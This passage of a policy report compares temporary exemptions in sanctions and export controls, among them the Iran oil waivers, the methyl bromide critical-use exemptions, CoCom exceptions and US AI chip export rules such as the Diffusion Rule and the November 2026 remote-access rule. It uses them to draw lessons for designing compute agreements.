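SK Hynix tested this policy in 2026. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory plants in New York, but only if the US government allowed more American equipment into the company's plant in Dalian, China. Profits from Dalian would help pay for the New York plants. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, maintained that the United States did not want to send China more equipment for expansion, but the Commerce Department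 never formally refused the license.

On December 4, 2026, Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm had given up the New York plan. BIS had still not granted the licenses for Dalian. One person familiar with the decision also blamed a weak market for the type of memory Solidigm makes, so the lack of licenses may not have been the deciding factor. But BIS had kept its limit in place while a very large investment was at stake, which it had less opportunity to do under the open-ended exemption.

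An annual license also gives companies a reason to buy early. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, found that both companies were raising their spending on equipment in China through 2027, even as access to Western tools became less predictable. (NAND is memory that keeps data when the power is off.) Chinese competition gave them other reasons to invest, but uncertainty about the next license probably played a part. The obvious way to prevent stockpiling is to limit the quantity companies can buy under each license.

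Annual licenses give officials more power over equipment than they would over AI chips, because a chipmaking plant needs a steady supply of spare parts and regular servicing. SK Hynix was negotiating a separate 2027 license to keep its Dalian plant running. If the United States refused to renew the license, the plant's output would probably decline over time.

### The suspended rule on subsidiaries

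For years, a company on the Entity List could often get around its listing by buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. On September 30, 2025, BIS published a rule extending its restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones, much as OFAC does with blocked persons. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later as part of a trade truce in which China paused new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need.

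Four days before the suspension was due to end in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason and said it would consider public comments on the original rule in a later rulemaking. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the truce, which is the likely explanation.

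While the suspension lasts, it exempts everything the rule would have added. The effect on the most advanced AI chips is limited, because exporters need a license to send those to China whoever the buyer is. The suspension matters more for chipmaking equipment, parts and less advanced chips. Exporters also have to be ready to check who owns their customers in case the rule returns. In November, they had four days' notice that it would not return.

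### What makes a temporary license end

These cases suggest that a temporary license is more likely to end if officials commit to a final date, give the beneficiary a task it can finish, and make renewal difficult. Five cases are too few to prove this, but they show how each condition can fail.

| Permission | Final date announced? | Task to finish | Cost of renewal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
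| Rusal's license | No | Reduce Deripaska's ownership and control | Continued uncertainty and mounting concessions | OFAC lifted the sanctions after nine months |
| GAZ's license | Only in the last weeks | Change its ownership, which Russia could block | Reports and certificates | Ended after four years, because of a war |
| Huawei's temporary license | Yes, three months ahead | Move networks and users to other suppliers | Very little | Ended after almost 15 months |
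| Annual licenses for Korean-owned plants | No | None | A new application and a limit on quantity | Continuing, without the expansion SK Hynix wanted |
| Suspension of the subsidiaries rule | A date, but BIS moved it | Reach a trade settlement with China | None for BIS, while ending it could upset the truce | Extended to January 2027 |

An expiry date alone does little to prevent renewal, since all these permissions had one. Huawei's final date worked because BIS announced it as final and had little to lose by keeping to it. Requiring a company to complete a task works only if the company can do it and officials can check the result. Rusal's owners could rearrange their shares, but GAZ needed the Russian government's approval. BIS also can't complete a trade settlement alone, and China may benefit from leaving the talks unfinished.

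Requirements for renewal matter most when the government would otherwise find it easiest to renew. The incentives favor extending the suspension of the subsidiaries rule, because BIS can do so with a short notice, while ending the suspension might provoke China. No drafting can fully solve this problem, because the rule became something to bargain with.

Some activities do not need to end. For example, if the US government wants the Korean-owned plants to keep running, it could give them a standing permission with a limit on equipment, so that companies could plan. Annual renewal is useful mainly if officials expect to change the limit.

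For durable goods, officials could reduce the quantity allowed at each renewal. Suppose a license first allows 10,000 chips. Five renewals on the same terms would bring the total to 60,000. If each renewal instead allowed half as many chips as the previous license period, the total after five would be about 19,700, and it would stay below 20,000 however many times officials renewed the license. They could still change the schedule under pressure, but if it were public, they would have to do so openly.

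## Waivers granted to countries

A law that Congress passed in December 2011 included an exemption that let countries keep buying Iranian oil as long as they bought less each time the United States reviewed them. When one government exempts another, other governments notice and may ask why they are still complying. The same problem arose under a treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals and in a Cold War committee on technology exports, and was dealt with in different ways.

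### Buying less Iranian oil every 180 days

Most countries paid for Iranian oil through Iran's central bank. Section 1245 of the 2011 law required the president to cut any foreign bank off from the American banking system if it carried out a significant transaction with the central bank or with a sanctioned Iranian bank. The threat was serious because a large international bank can hardly operate without access to dollars.

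Full enforcement of the U.S. sanctions law on Iranian oil would have made allies such as Japan choose almost overnight between Iranian oil and access to American banks, and it would have raised the price of oil for everyone. The law therefore exempted the banks of any country that had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian crude. The president must make that finding again every 180 days, according to the text on the U.S. Treasury website.

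The law set no percentage for the reduction. *Treasury Issues Guidance Concerning National Defense Authorization Act Sanctions on Iran* explained how officials would judge one. Katzman (2019), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reports in *Iran Oil Sanctions Exceptions Ended* that in practice a country had to buy about 20% less Iranian oil than in the previous period. At that rate, a country that started at 100,000 barrels a day would be buying about 51,000 after three reviews and 33,000 after five.

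Officials compared each country's purchases of Iranian oil with its own earlier purchases and exempted its banks from sanctions if it had cut back. If India bought oil that Japan had given up, India's purchases would rise and its banks would lose the exemption. Every buyer had to keep reducing its purchases to stay exempt, so the exemption itself helped reduce Iran's oil sales.

Japan and ten members of the European Union were the first to qualify, in March 2012. Officials said at a State Department briefing, reprinted by the New Zealand news site Scoop, that renewal would depend on "ongoing reductions". By the end of the year 20 countries and economies had qualified. In a December statement on Iranian oil purchases, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that nine of them, including China, India, South Korea and Turkey, had qualified again after further cuts. The ten European countries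 had bought no Iranian oil since July, when an EU embargo took full effect. The exception was still useful to them because it covered all dealings with Iran's central bank, including those unrelated to oil.

Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, so the exemptions still let through about 44% of the earlier volume. The economy shrank by about 10% in two years, and *Iran Sanctions* (Katzman, 2015) credits the wider international sanctions with helping to bring Iran to accept limits on its nuclear program. From February 2013, buyers also had to hold the money from most of the remaining oil sales in local accounts, which Iran could use mainly for local goods.

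The exception explains only part of the fall. The EU, which had been one of Iran's largest customers, stopped buying under its own embargo. A former ambassador told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee in 2015 that American diplomats also pressed the main Asian buyers and Turkey to find other suppliers. But the exception gave those buyers a reason to agree and let them adjust over a couple of years.

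Under an interim nuclear deal, the United States stopped asking buyers for further cuts. A White House *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Presidential Determination* from late 2014 acknowledged that the oil market could have absorbed more cuts, but explained that the United States had agreed to a pause in return for Iranian steps that had halted and partly reversed the nuclear program. In January 2016, after the full deal took effect, President Obama waived the provision altogether. Iran's exports quickly returned to 2.5 million barrels a day, so buyers had held back only while they faced the threat of sanctions.

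President Trump left the deal in May 2018. When the provision came back into force that November, the United States granted exceptions to China, India, Italy, Greece, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey. By the end of March 2019 exports were back down to about 1.1 million barrels a day, and Taiwan, Greece and Italy had stopped buying. On April 22 the State Department announced that it would not renew any of the exceptions when they expired on May 2, although some customers had expected another 180 days.

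The decision to end the waivers aimed to bring Iran's oil exports to zero, but it also removed the reward for partial cooperation. A country could previously protect its banks by cutting its purchases by a fifth. Afterward it risked much the same penalty however much it bought. Katzman observed that Japan and South Korea had always complied strictly, even though South Korea's petrochemical industry depended on a light oil that Iran supplied. Exports fell much further at first, but China kept buying, as it had said it would, and by 2026 it was Iran's only major customer. Ending the waivers therefore hurt the buyers that had complied most and left the largest buyer with less competition for the oil.

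### Methyl bromide and the test for a critical use

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers use to clear soil of pests before planting, and it damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by January 2005 and developing countries by January 2015. Treaty members could grant each other exemptions for "critical" uses, normally for one year at a time.

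The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* sets the test. A government must first determine that losing the chemical for a particular use would cause "a significant market disruption" and that users have no feasible alternative that suits their crops and is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, members should allow new production only if users have taken every feasible step to reduce use and emissions, existing stocks are insufficient, and someone is making a proper effort to develop alternatives and get them approved, with research programs already running in developed countries.

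The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of experts from many countries, reviews each request. It checks everything except the market disruption, which the applying government judges for itself. The panel's methyl bromide committee can recommend the full amount, recommend less, or say it cannot assess the request without more information. Committee members declare their interests and try to reach consensus, and the parties to the treaty then decide.

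Canada's last request shows how detailed the process became. Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes for one strawberry nursery business on Prince Edward Island, where the provincial government had ruled out the main replacement chemicals over concerns about groundwater. The committee asked further questions before recommending the full amount, which was 26% less than members had approved for the previous year.

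The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9* also requires the panel to publish, for each category of use, how much a country requested, how much members approved and how much the country then licensed or used. Except for the final approval for 2025, the figures for developed countries below come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

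| Year | Tonnes sought | Tonnes approved | Approved for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 6,749 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 4,262 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 562 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 235 |
| 2020 | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 |

From 2005 to 2013 the approved total fell by about a third a year, close to the 36% that two 20% cuts each year would produce. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which approved 2.85 tonnes for Canada, records Canada's promise not to ask again for 2026. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that no country asked for an exemption for that year.

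### The complaint about American growers

The early years looked much less successful. In December 2004, the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth (2004) reported that industrialized countries had won exemptions for more than 2,600 extra tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, in addition to a larger amount agreed that March. Some treaty members and environmental groups opposed the exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, while growers said they would otherwise have to use more expensive and less effective treatments.

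The complaint against the United States was strong. In 2003 and 2004, the treaty limited developed countries' supply to 30% of their baselines, the amounts from which it measured cuts. American use was supposed to end in 2005, but the country's exemption for that year allowed use equal to 37% of its baseline, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

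American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in storage in 2004, more than the entire American exemption for the following year, and still had 9,974 tonnes in 2005. The test allowed new production only when stocks ran short, yet the United States produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005. The panel has pointed out that stocks are private property and that trade needs some inventory. Both points are fair, but they hardly explain a reserve of that size. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the EPA over the issue. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit ruled that American courts could not enforce decisions that treaty members had made after the United States ratified the treaty.

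Treaty members put some pressure on countries to use their stocks. For 2006, they set permitted production below the exemption for some countries, which had to make up the difference from stocks, according to a decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. They were less strict about the size of requests. The United States had received about 90% of what it requested by the time of the EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. Its approved exemptions totaled about 42,000 tonnes between 2005 and 2016.

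A high approval rate can mean that reviewers are lenient or that governments ask only for what they can justify. The EPA did screen growers' applications before the US government made its request. Either way, the requests kept shrinking. Governments had to file national plans for phasing out critical uses, and they could ask for more only in unforeseen circumstances. A country that had managed with 500 tonnes one year would struggle to justify 600 the next.

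The treaty also permanently exempts methyl bromide fumigation for quarantine, which keeps foreign pests out, and before shipping, with no annual limit and no test of alternatives. Countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024. Only the United States counts treating plant nursery soil as quarantine, and a 2009 estimate put this use at up to 1,476 tonnes. Other countries treated it as a controlled use and phased it out. The panel believes that several alternatives work at least as well before shipping, though some quarantine uses may last much longer because of the pests involved. The amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere stopped falling around 2019.

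### CoCom and the power to refuse

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The controls also covered China. CoCom is the closest precedent for an agreement among countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, because its members restricted what they sold to others. It rested on an informal understanding and had no power to punish a member. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), a research agency that served Congress, explained in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* that some governments might have left if forced to defend CoCom in public.

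CoCom members kept a common list of embargoed goods, including industrial products with military uses, such as computers. A company that wanted to sell one of these to a communist country applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for a one-time exception. Representatives met weekly in Paris to consider the requests, and a single member could block any of them.

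| Year | Requests for exceptions | American requests | Requests refused | American requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 12 | 0 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 22 | 0 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 36 | 0 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 31 | 0 |

The Office of Technology Assessment's figures separate American requests from the rest but do not break down the rest by country. The United States was the strictest member and objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed in 1977, yet it made about 42% of all requests over the four years and never had one refused.

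There were legitimate reasons for this. American companies led the world in computers, which made up 63% of the value of approved exceptions in 1977, and the US government had already screened their applications under tougher national rules. American sales were also smaller on average, and made up $55 million of the $214 million approved that year. But an ally whose request the United States had just blocked could not easily check these reasons.

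CoCom approved about 98% of the requests it decided in those years. This rate is poor evidence that the veto was weak, because it excludes requests that governments withdrew, other difficult cases they kept from the committee, and 176 requests from 1977 that were still pending when the figures were compiled. The committee was supposed to decide within 18 days, with extensions, and the United States broke the timetable more than any other member. Allies suspected that it was delaying their sales to help American companies. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that members blocked exports of products they could not yet make themselves, then dropped their objections once they could.

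In the 1980s a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, looked for evidence that the United States was using the process to gain an unfair commercial advantage. It found none, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The suspicion was still damaging, and CoCom's secrecy added to it. Even member governments had no convenient record of past decisions. The panel proposed a file of precedents for members and a public version, released with a delay of about six months and without commercially useful details.

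Exceptions had also helped to keep CoCom together. A 1951 American law provided for ending aid to allies that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. By agreeing to exceptions, the United States gave itself grounds for continuing the aid, and it never cut off an ally under the law. As a last resort, a member could declare a "national interest exception" and export despite a refusal. Members had done so only about 12 times in 30 years, according to a State Department official. This is roughly how an escape clause should work, though members that used it angered their allies rather than owing them formal compensation.

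### A policy of no exceptions

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop approving exceptions for embargoed goods going to the Soviet Union. The policy lasted until 1989, the year Soviet troops left Afghanistan. It ended the argument over individual sales, but companies still wanted to sell these goods, and the disagreement shifted to which goods should be embargoed.

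A single member could also keep an item on that list. The National Academies panel thought this was a mistake, because governments that no longer believed in a control would claim to support it but enforce it loosely, and nobody could force them to do more. European officials told the panel that including goods of little military importance undermined the legitimacy of the process. After a ten-year debate, CoCom removed less powerful computers from the list. Because no exceptions were available, deciding what belonged on the list mattered much more.

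American policy outside CoCom made the strain worse. After the invasion, President Carter had restricted sales to the Soviet Union of grain, the one product in which the United States had dominated the Soviet market. President Reagan lifted the restrictions in 1981 under pressure from farmers. In 1982 he tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline, even under contracts they had already signed. Companies in France, Britain, West Germany and Italy defied the order, and the United States withdrew it that November. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) reports that Europeans called the American position hypocritical. Neither dispute involved a CoCom exception, but allies who were giving up sales would have found it hard to ignore the relief for American farmers.

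In 1979, West German officials warned that CoCom might fall apart if it treated China more generously than the Soviet Union. CoCom began giving China this better treatment in 1985, at American request, by letting members sell it more advanced goods without a full review. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes this as the main change in the treatment of any target country since CoCom began. CoCom lasted nine years after the change, which caused less trouble than Washington's relief for its own farmers, probably because it applied to all members' exports.

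CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War ended. Members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, agree on control lists, but none has a veto, so each government decides on its own exports and can exempt its exporters whenever it likes. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes that Russia belongs to the arrangement, and that some members of Congress doubted the arrangement could coordinate controls effectively.

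### What one country's exemption does to the others

A seller that holds back loses money if a competitor can take the order. In 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French company. An exemption for one seller hurts the others in the same way, because they lose the sale and the target still gets the product. The CoCom veto let the other members block such exemptions. It also gave them a reason to approve each other's requests, since a government that blocked too many could expect trouble getting its own approved.

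The risk with Iran's customers was that one country would buy what another had given up. Comparing each country with its own past purchases largely prevented this while the exceptions lasted. Nobody designed the methyl bromide rules to protect growers who had switched to alternatives against competitors who had not, but some countries did not wait for the United States. The EU's approved amount fell from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to zero in 2009, while the United States kept receiving exemptions for another seven years. Better alternatives and Europe's own policies probably explain much of that drop. It also helped that Europeans could see the American amount falling each year, which made it harder to argue that the treaty no longer had any force.

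This suggests that a country receiving a chip exemption should have to justify it again each time, against its own previous use, and that the other members should be able to see the amounts. The critical-use test would work fairly well for chips. A country would have to show that it could not do the work with chips it already had, weaker chips or rented computing power, and independent engineers could check most of that. They would find it harder to judge whether a country "needs" a larger AI model, because the country can always cite a rival's progress as a reason.

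### Why the same schedule works differently for chips

Buyers use up oil and methyl bromide, so the exempted activity stops when the exemption ends, but chips keep working afterward. CoCom also dealt with durable goods, such as computers and machine tools, and its members decided on each sale before delivery.

Suppose a compute agreement, like those some proposed AI treaties would create, lets a country import 100,000 chips in the first year and a third fewer each year after that, which is about the rate at which methyl bromide exemptions fell. If each chip works for five years, the country's computing power rises for most of that time even as its imports fall.

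| Year | Chips imported that year | Chips working at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 44,000 | 211,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 260,000 |
| 6 | 13,000 | 174,000 |
| 8 | 6,000 | 77,000 |

By the fifth year imports have fallen by 80%, but the country has 2.6 times as many working chips as it had at the end of the first year, so an annual report on imports would overstate progress. The number of working chips drops below its starting point only in the eighth year, and newer chips would be faster than the ones they replaced. The members of such an agreement should therefore limit and publish the total computing power in use. A country could then receive new chips only as its old ones wore out or as inspectors confirmed that it had retired them.

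Rented computing power is more like oil. If an exempt country uses chips in another member's data center, the owner can cut off access the day the exemption ends. The country would keep any model it had already trained and copied, but it could not train the next one there. Governments that expect to change their minds should prefer to exempt access rather than chip exports.

Checking the totals would also be harder than it was for methyl bromide. Scientists can compare what countries report with the amount of the gas in the air, which is how they found thousands of tonnes of unexplained emissions from China. Chips in a building leave no such trace, so members would have to count them at the few factories that make them and track them from there. All members should also report their stocks from the start. The methyl bromide rules require this only of countries asking for an exemption, and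 the panel suspects that other countries hold about 1,000 unreported tonnes.

A CoCom-style veto suits goods that nobody can take back, but its delays would be a serious problem. CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases. Chip companies release new products every year or two, so a government could seriously harm a competitor just by asking for more time. A fixed deadline, after which the objecting government must give its reasons to the other members, would make that tactic harder to hide. The National Academies panel's idea of publishing decisions after a six-month delay would also suit chips, since most of the commercial secrets in an order would have lost their value by then.

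## Exemptions for trusted buyers and allied countries

A government can decide in advance which buyers or countries it trusts and let them import chips without a license for each shipment. CoCom's members reviewed every sale of embargoed goods, which took weeks, but most chip sales to allied countries carry much less risk than those sales did. In return for the exemption, a trusted buyer usually accepts vetting before the first delivery, then reports what it receives and admits inspectors. Because officials can no longer stop a particular sale, they have to be able to find out afterward where the goods went.

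### Validated end users and the inspection problem

BIS started its validated end user program in 2007 for civilian companies in China, and approved the first five that October. Each had to agree to let American officials visit, but the Chinese government decided whether those officials could enter the country and do their work. In 2008 GAO found that the United States had no agreement with the Chinese government covering such visits, and recommended suspending the program in China until it had one. The two governments reached an understanding in January 2009.

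Vetting also assesses a company at only one point in time. The chipmaker SMIC was one of the first five companies approved, in 2007. In 2020, BIS put it on the Entity List over suspected links to the Chinese military. The original approval may have been reasonable, but SMIC had since had 13 years to grow and find new customers.

The program covered factories and laboratories until October 2024, when BIS extended it to data centers outside the arms-embargoed countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a data center had to meet strict physical security and cybersecurity requirements to qualify. Applicants also had to tell BIS about their owners and customers.

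Data centers partly suit this arrangement because the chips stay in a known building where an inspector can count them. But a count doesn't show who is renting the chips, so BIS also has to vet the customers. In the mid-2020s, BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad to check on every kind of controlled product.

### The AI Diffusion Rule as a system of exemptions

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to apply the same exchange to the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule required licenses worldwide but offered most buyers conditional exemptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarizes its aim as giving the largest chip clusters to companies and countries willing to accept security measures.

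The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and the existing restrictions stayed in force for all of them. The middle tier was all other countries, including Israel, Switzerland, India, Singapore and Poland. The table converts the limits into NVIDIA H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s.

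| Way to get chips | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for allies | Companies based in the top tier, for use there | None |
| Small orders | Any buyer outside the bottom tier | 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s |
| Universal approval | Vetted companies based in the top tier | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one country outside the top tier, and 25% in all of them together |
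| National approval | Other vetted companies, for one country at a time | About 5.1 billion TPP by the end of 2027, or 320,000 H100s |
| Ordinary license | Other buyers in the middle tier | 790 million TPP for each country through 2027, about 50,000 H100s |

Universal approval was the most valuable kind. A company such as Microsoft could go through vetting once and then build data centers in most of the world, provided it met the security standards and kept at least half its computing power in the United States. Companies based in the middle tier could get only national approval, however good their security was.

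For some transactions, the exception for allies also required the buyer to certify that it would not pass the chips on, or rent out access to them, outside the top tier, JD Supra reports. If the shipments totaled more than 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), BIS had to receive the certificate before the first one left.

The allowance for small orders was meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and it would have spared them and BIS a lot of work. It was still fairly large. Running 1,700 H100s for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a realistic rate for a big training run, would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk and six times the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3. Because the allowance applied to each buyer, ten companies that concealed a common owner could have imported 17,000 chips a year together.

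### Why companies and allies objected

American chip and cloud companies argued that the limits would send foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. This objection applied more to the future than to 2025, when Chinese companies could not make enough advanced chips for their own market. The effect on planning was a better reason to worry, since a country's remaining allotment would depend on what other buyers there had already ordered.

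Allied governments objected more to their tier than to the limits that came with it. The rule put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier, although goods move freely among all of them. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member, was unlikely to reach its limit soon, but the rule grouped it with countries that had no alliance with the United States.

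Defenders of the rule reasonably argued that if controls covered only China, buyers there could still get chips through any country that imported them without limit and did not track where they went. The limits for vetted companies were also generous. But the rule used a country's place in American foreign policy to estimate how likely its companies were to divert chips, and the two are only loosely related.

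The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. The new administration abandoned the rule two days before that period ended, saying it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". According to Morrison Foerster, the formal repeal of November 19, 2026 removed several license exceptions and the controls on exporting the parameters of advanced models, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing.

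Dropping the rule also dropped the promise not to rent out access, which BIS did not try to restrict again until November 2026.

### What Gulf buyers gave in return

Exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have required licenses since October 2023, partly because of the two countries' ties to China. The Trump administration negotiated with each of the two separately instead of setting a limit for every country.

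Some of the conditions were about security. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment and give up Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. At more than 30,000 TPP per chip, each approval covered up to just over a billion TPP. Under the Diffusion Rule, ordinary licenses could have supplied each country with only 790 million TPP through 2027.

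The United States also asked for investment, and under a framework announced in May 2025 the Emirates agreed to build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as the ones it was building at home. Most American chip exemptions don't require buyers to invest. The requirement does nothing to reduce the risk of diversion, and it may make the security conditions harder to enforce, because a government that cuts off a buyer's chips could lose the buyer's investment too.

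Individual deals avoid insulting countries with an official ranking, and officials can withhold the next delivery if a buyer breaks its terms. But such deals are harder for others to accept as fair. The Commerce Department did not publish the detailed security terms when it announced the approvals, so another government would have trouble working out what it had to offer to get the same treatment.

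### The rule of November 19, 2026

The rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule replaced it with two new controls, one based on where chips go and the other on who uses them. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this before.

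The control on location requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while its Malaysian, Japanese and French competitors apply for licenses.

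This is defensible, since American courts can easily reach American companies, which have a lot to lose. But a Japanese company gets no credit under the rule for its home government's own controls on chip exports. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore was reviewing the measure. Singapore's government may care more that the rule also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and a lower status under American export rules.

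The control on users applies worldwide, and American ownership does not exempt a company from it. A supplier needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. A data center that takes on such customers after its chips arrive also needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export.

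| Transaction | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports H200s for its own use | Yes |
| An American company sends H200s to its own data center in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No, if the exporter files reports |
| The same data center then rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| A data center in France rents 500 H200s to a Chinese AI developer, its only such customer | No, because 500 come to 7.9 million TPP |
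| A data center in France rents 5,000 H200s to a Chinese retailer, only for recommending products | No |

### What 12 million TPP allows

At 15,832 TPP each, it takes about 760 H200s to reach the threshold. Their combined 16-bit peak is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, so at 40% utilization they would perform

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

in 90 days. That is about 70% of the compute behind DeepSeek's V3. In a year they would perform 9.5 × 10^24, just short of the EU's threshold. A Chinese developer could not train a leading model of 2026 on this amount, but it could do serious research with it, and more each year as algorithms improve.

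The developer could also rent just under the limit from several data centers. To prevent this, BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share work as a unified whole. This should catch a single training run spread over several sites, because those sites have to exchange results constantly. It will probably miss a developer that runs finished models for customers, or conducts many small experiments, at ten unconnected sites with 750 H200s each, or 7,500 in total. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest.

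The exception for "commercial recommender systems," the programs that choose which products or videos to show someone, depends on what the chips are used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security judges that these programs do not pose the same threat to national security. That seems right, but they can run on the same chips as a language model, and several of China's largest online retail and social media companies also develop advanced AI. To check that a customer qualifies, a data center would have to know what the customer was running, which many customers would regard as a trade secret.

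Data centers that were already over the threshold when the rule appeared must obtain a license within a 90-day period ending on February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." Applying by then is not enough, so a slow decision by BIS could expose a data center to restrictions even if it applied promptly. However, a customer already renting 10,000 H200s could complete a training run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the deadline and keep the model.

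Some notice was only fair, because BIS had told the industry from 2009 onward that renting out computing power was outside its rules. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". If BIS tried to punish companies for relying on its published opinions, others would have less reason to trust its next exemption.

### Megaspeed and exemption by location

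Until November 2026, companies based in Singapore generally did not need a license to import advanced AI chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, became a very large buyer under that exemption. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals with NVIDIA. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. No court has found that they did, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges as of December 1.

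The Department of Justice (2026) published the official timeline in a joint statement with Commerce. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA stopped selling to the company. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

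On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for any license. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the listing does not assert that diversion took place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

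Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police looked into suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence of an offense by the former chief executive, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Their investigation of Megaspeed continues.

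NVIDIA defends itself by saying that the government never formally told it to stop supplying Megaspeed. BIS can require a license for sales to a particular customer by sending the supplier an "is informed" letter, but NVIDIA told the *Financial Times* that it had blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without receiving one. Jensen Huang, who led the company at the time, told Congress in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that after Huang's interview on December 1, the Democrat Gregory Meeks said Huang had accepted under oath that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China, but this account does not establish that they went through Megaspeed.

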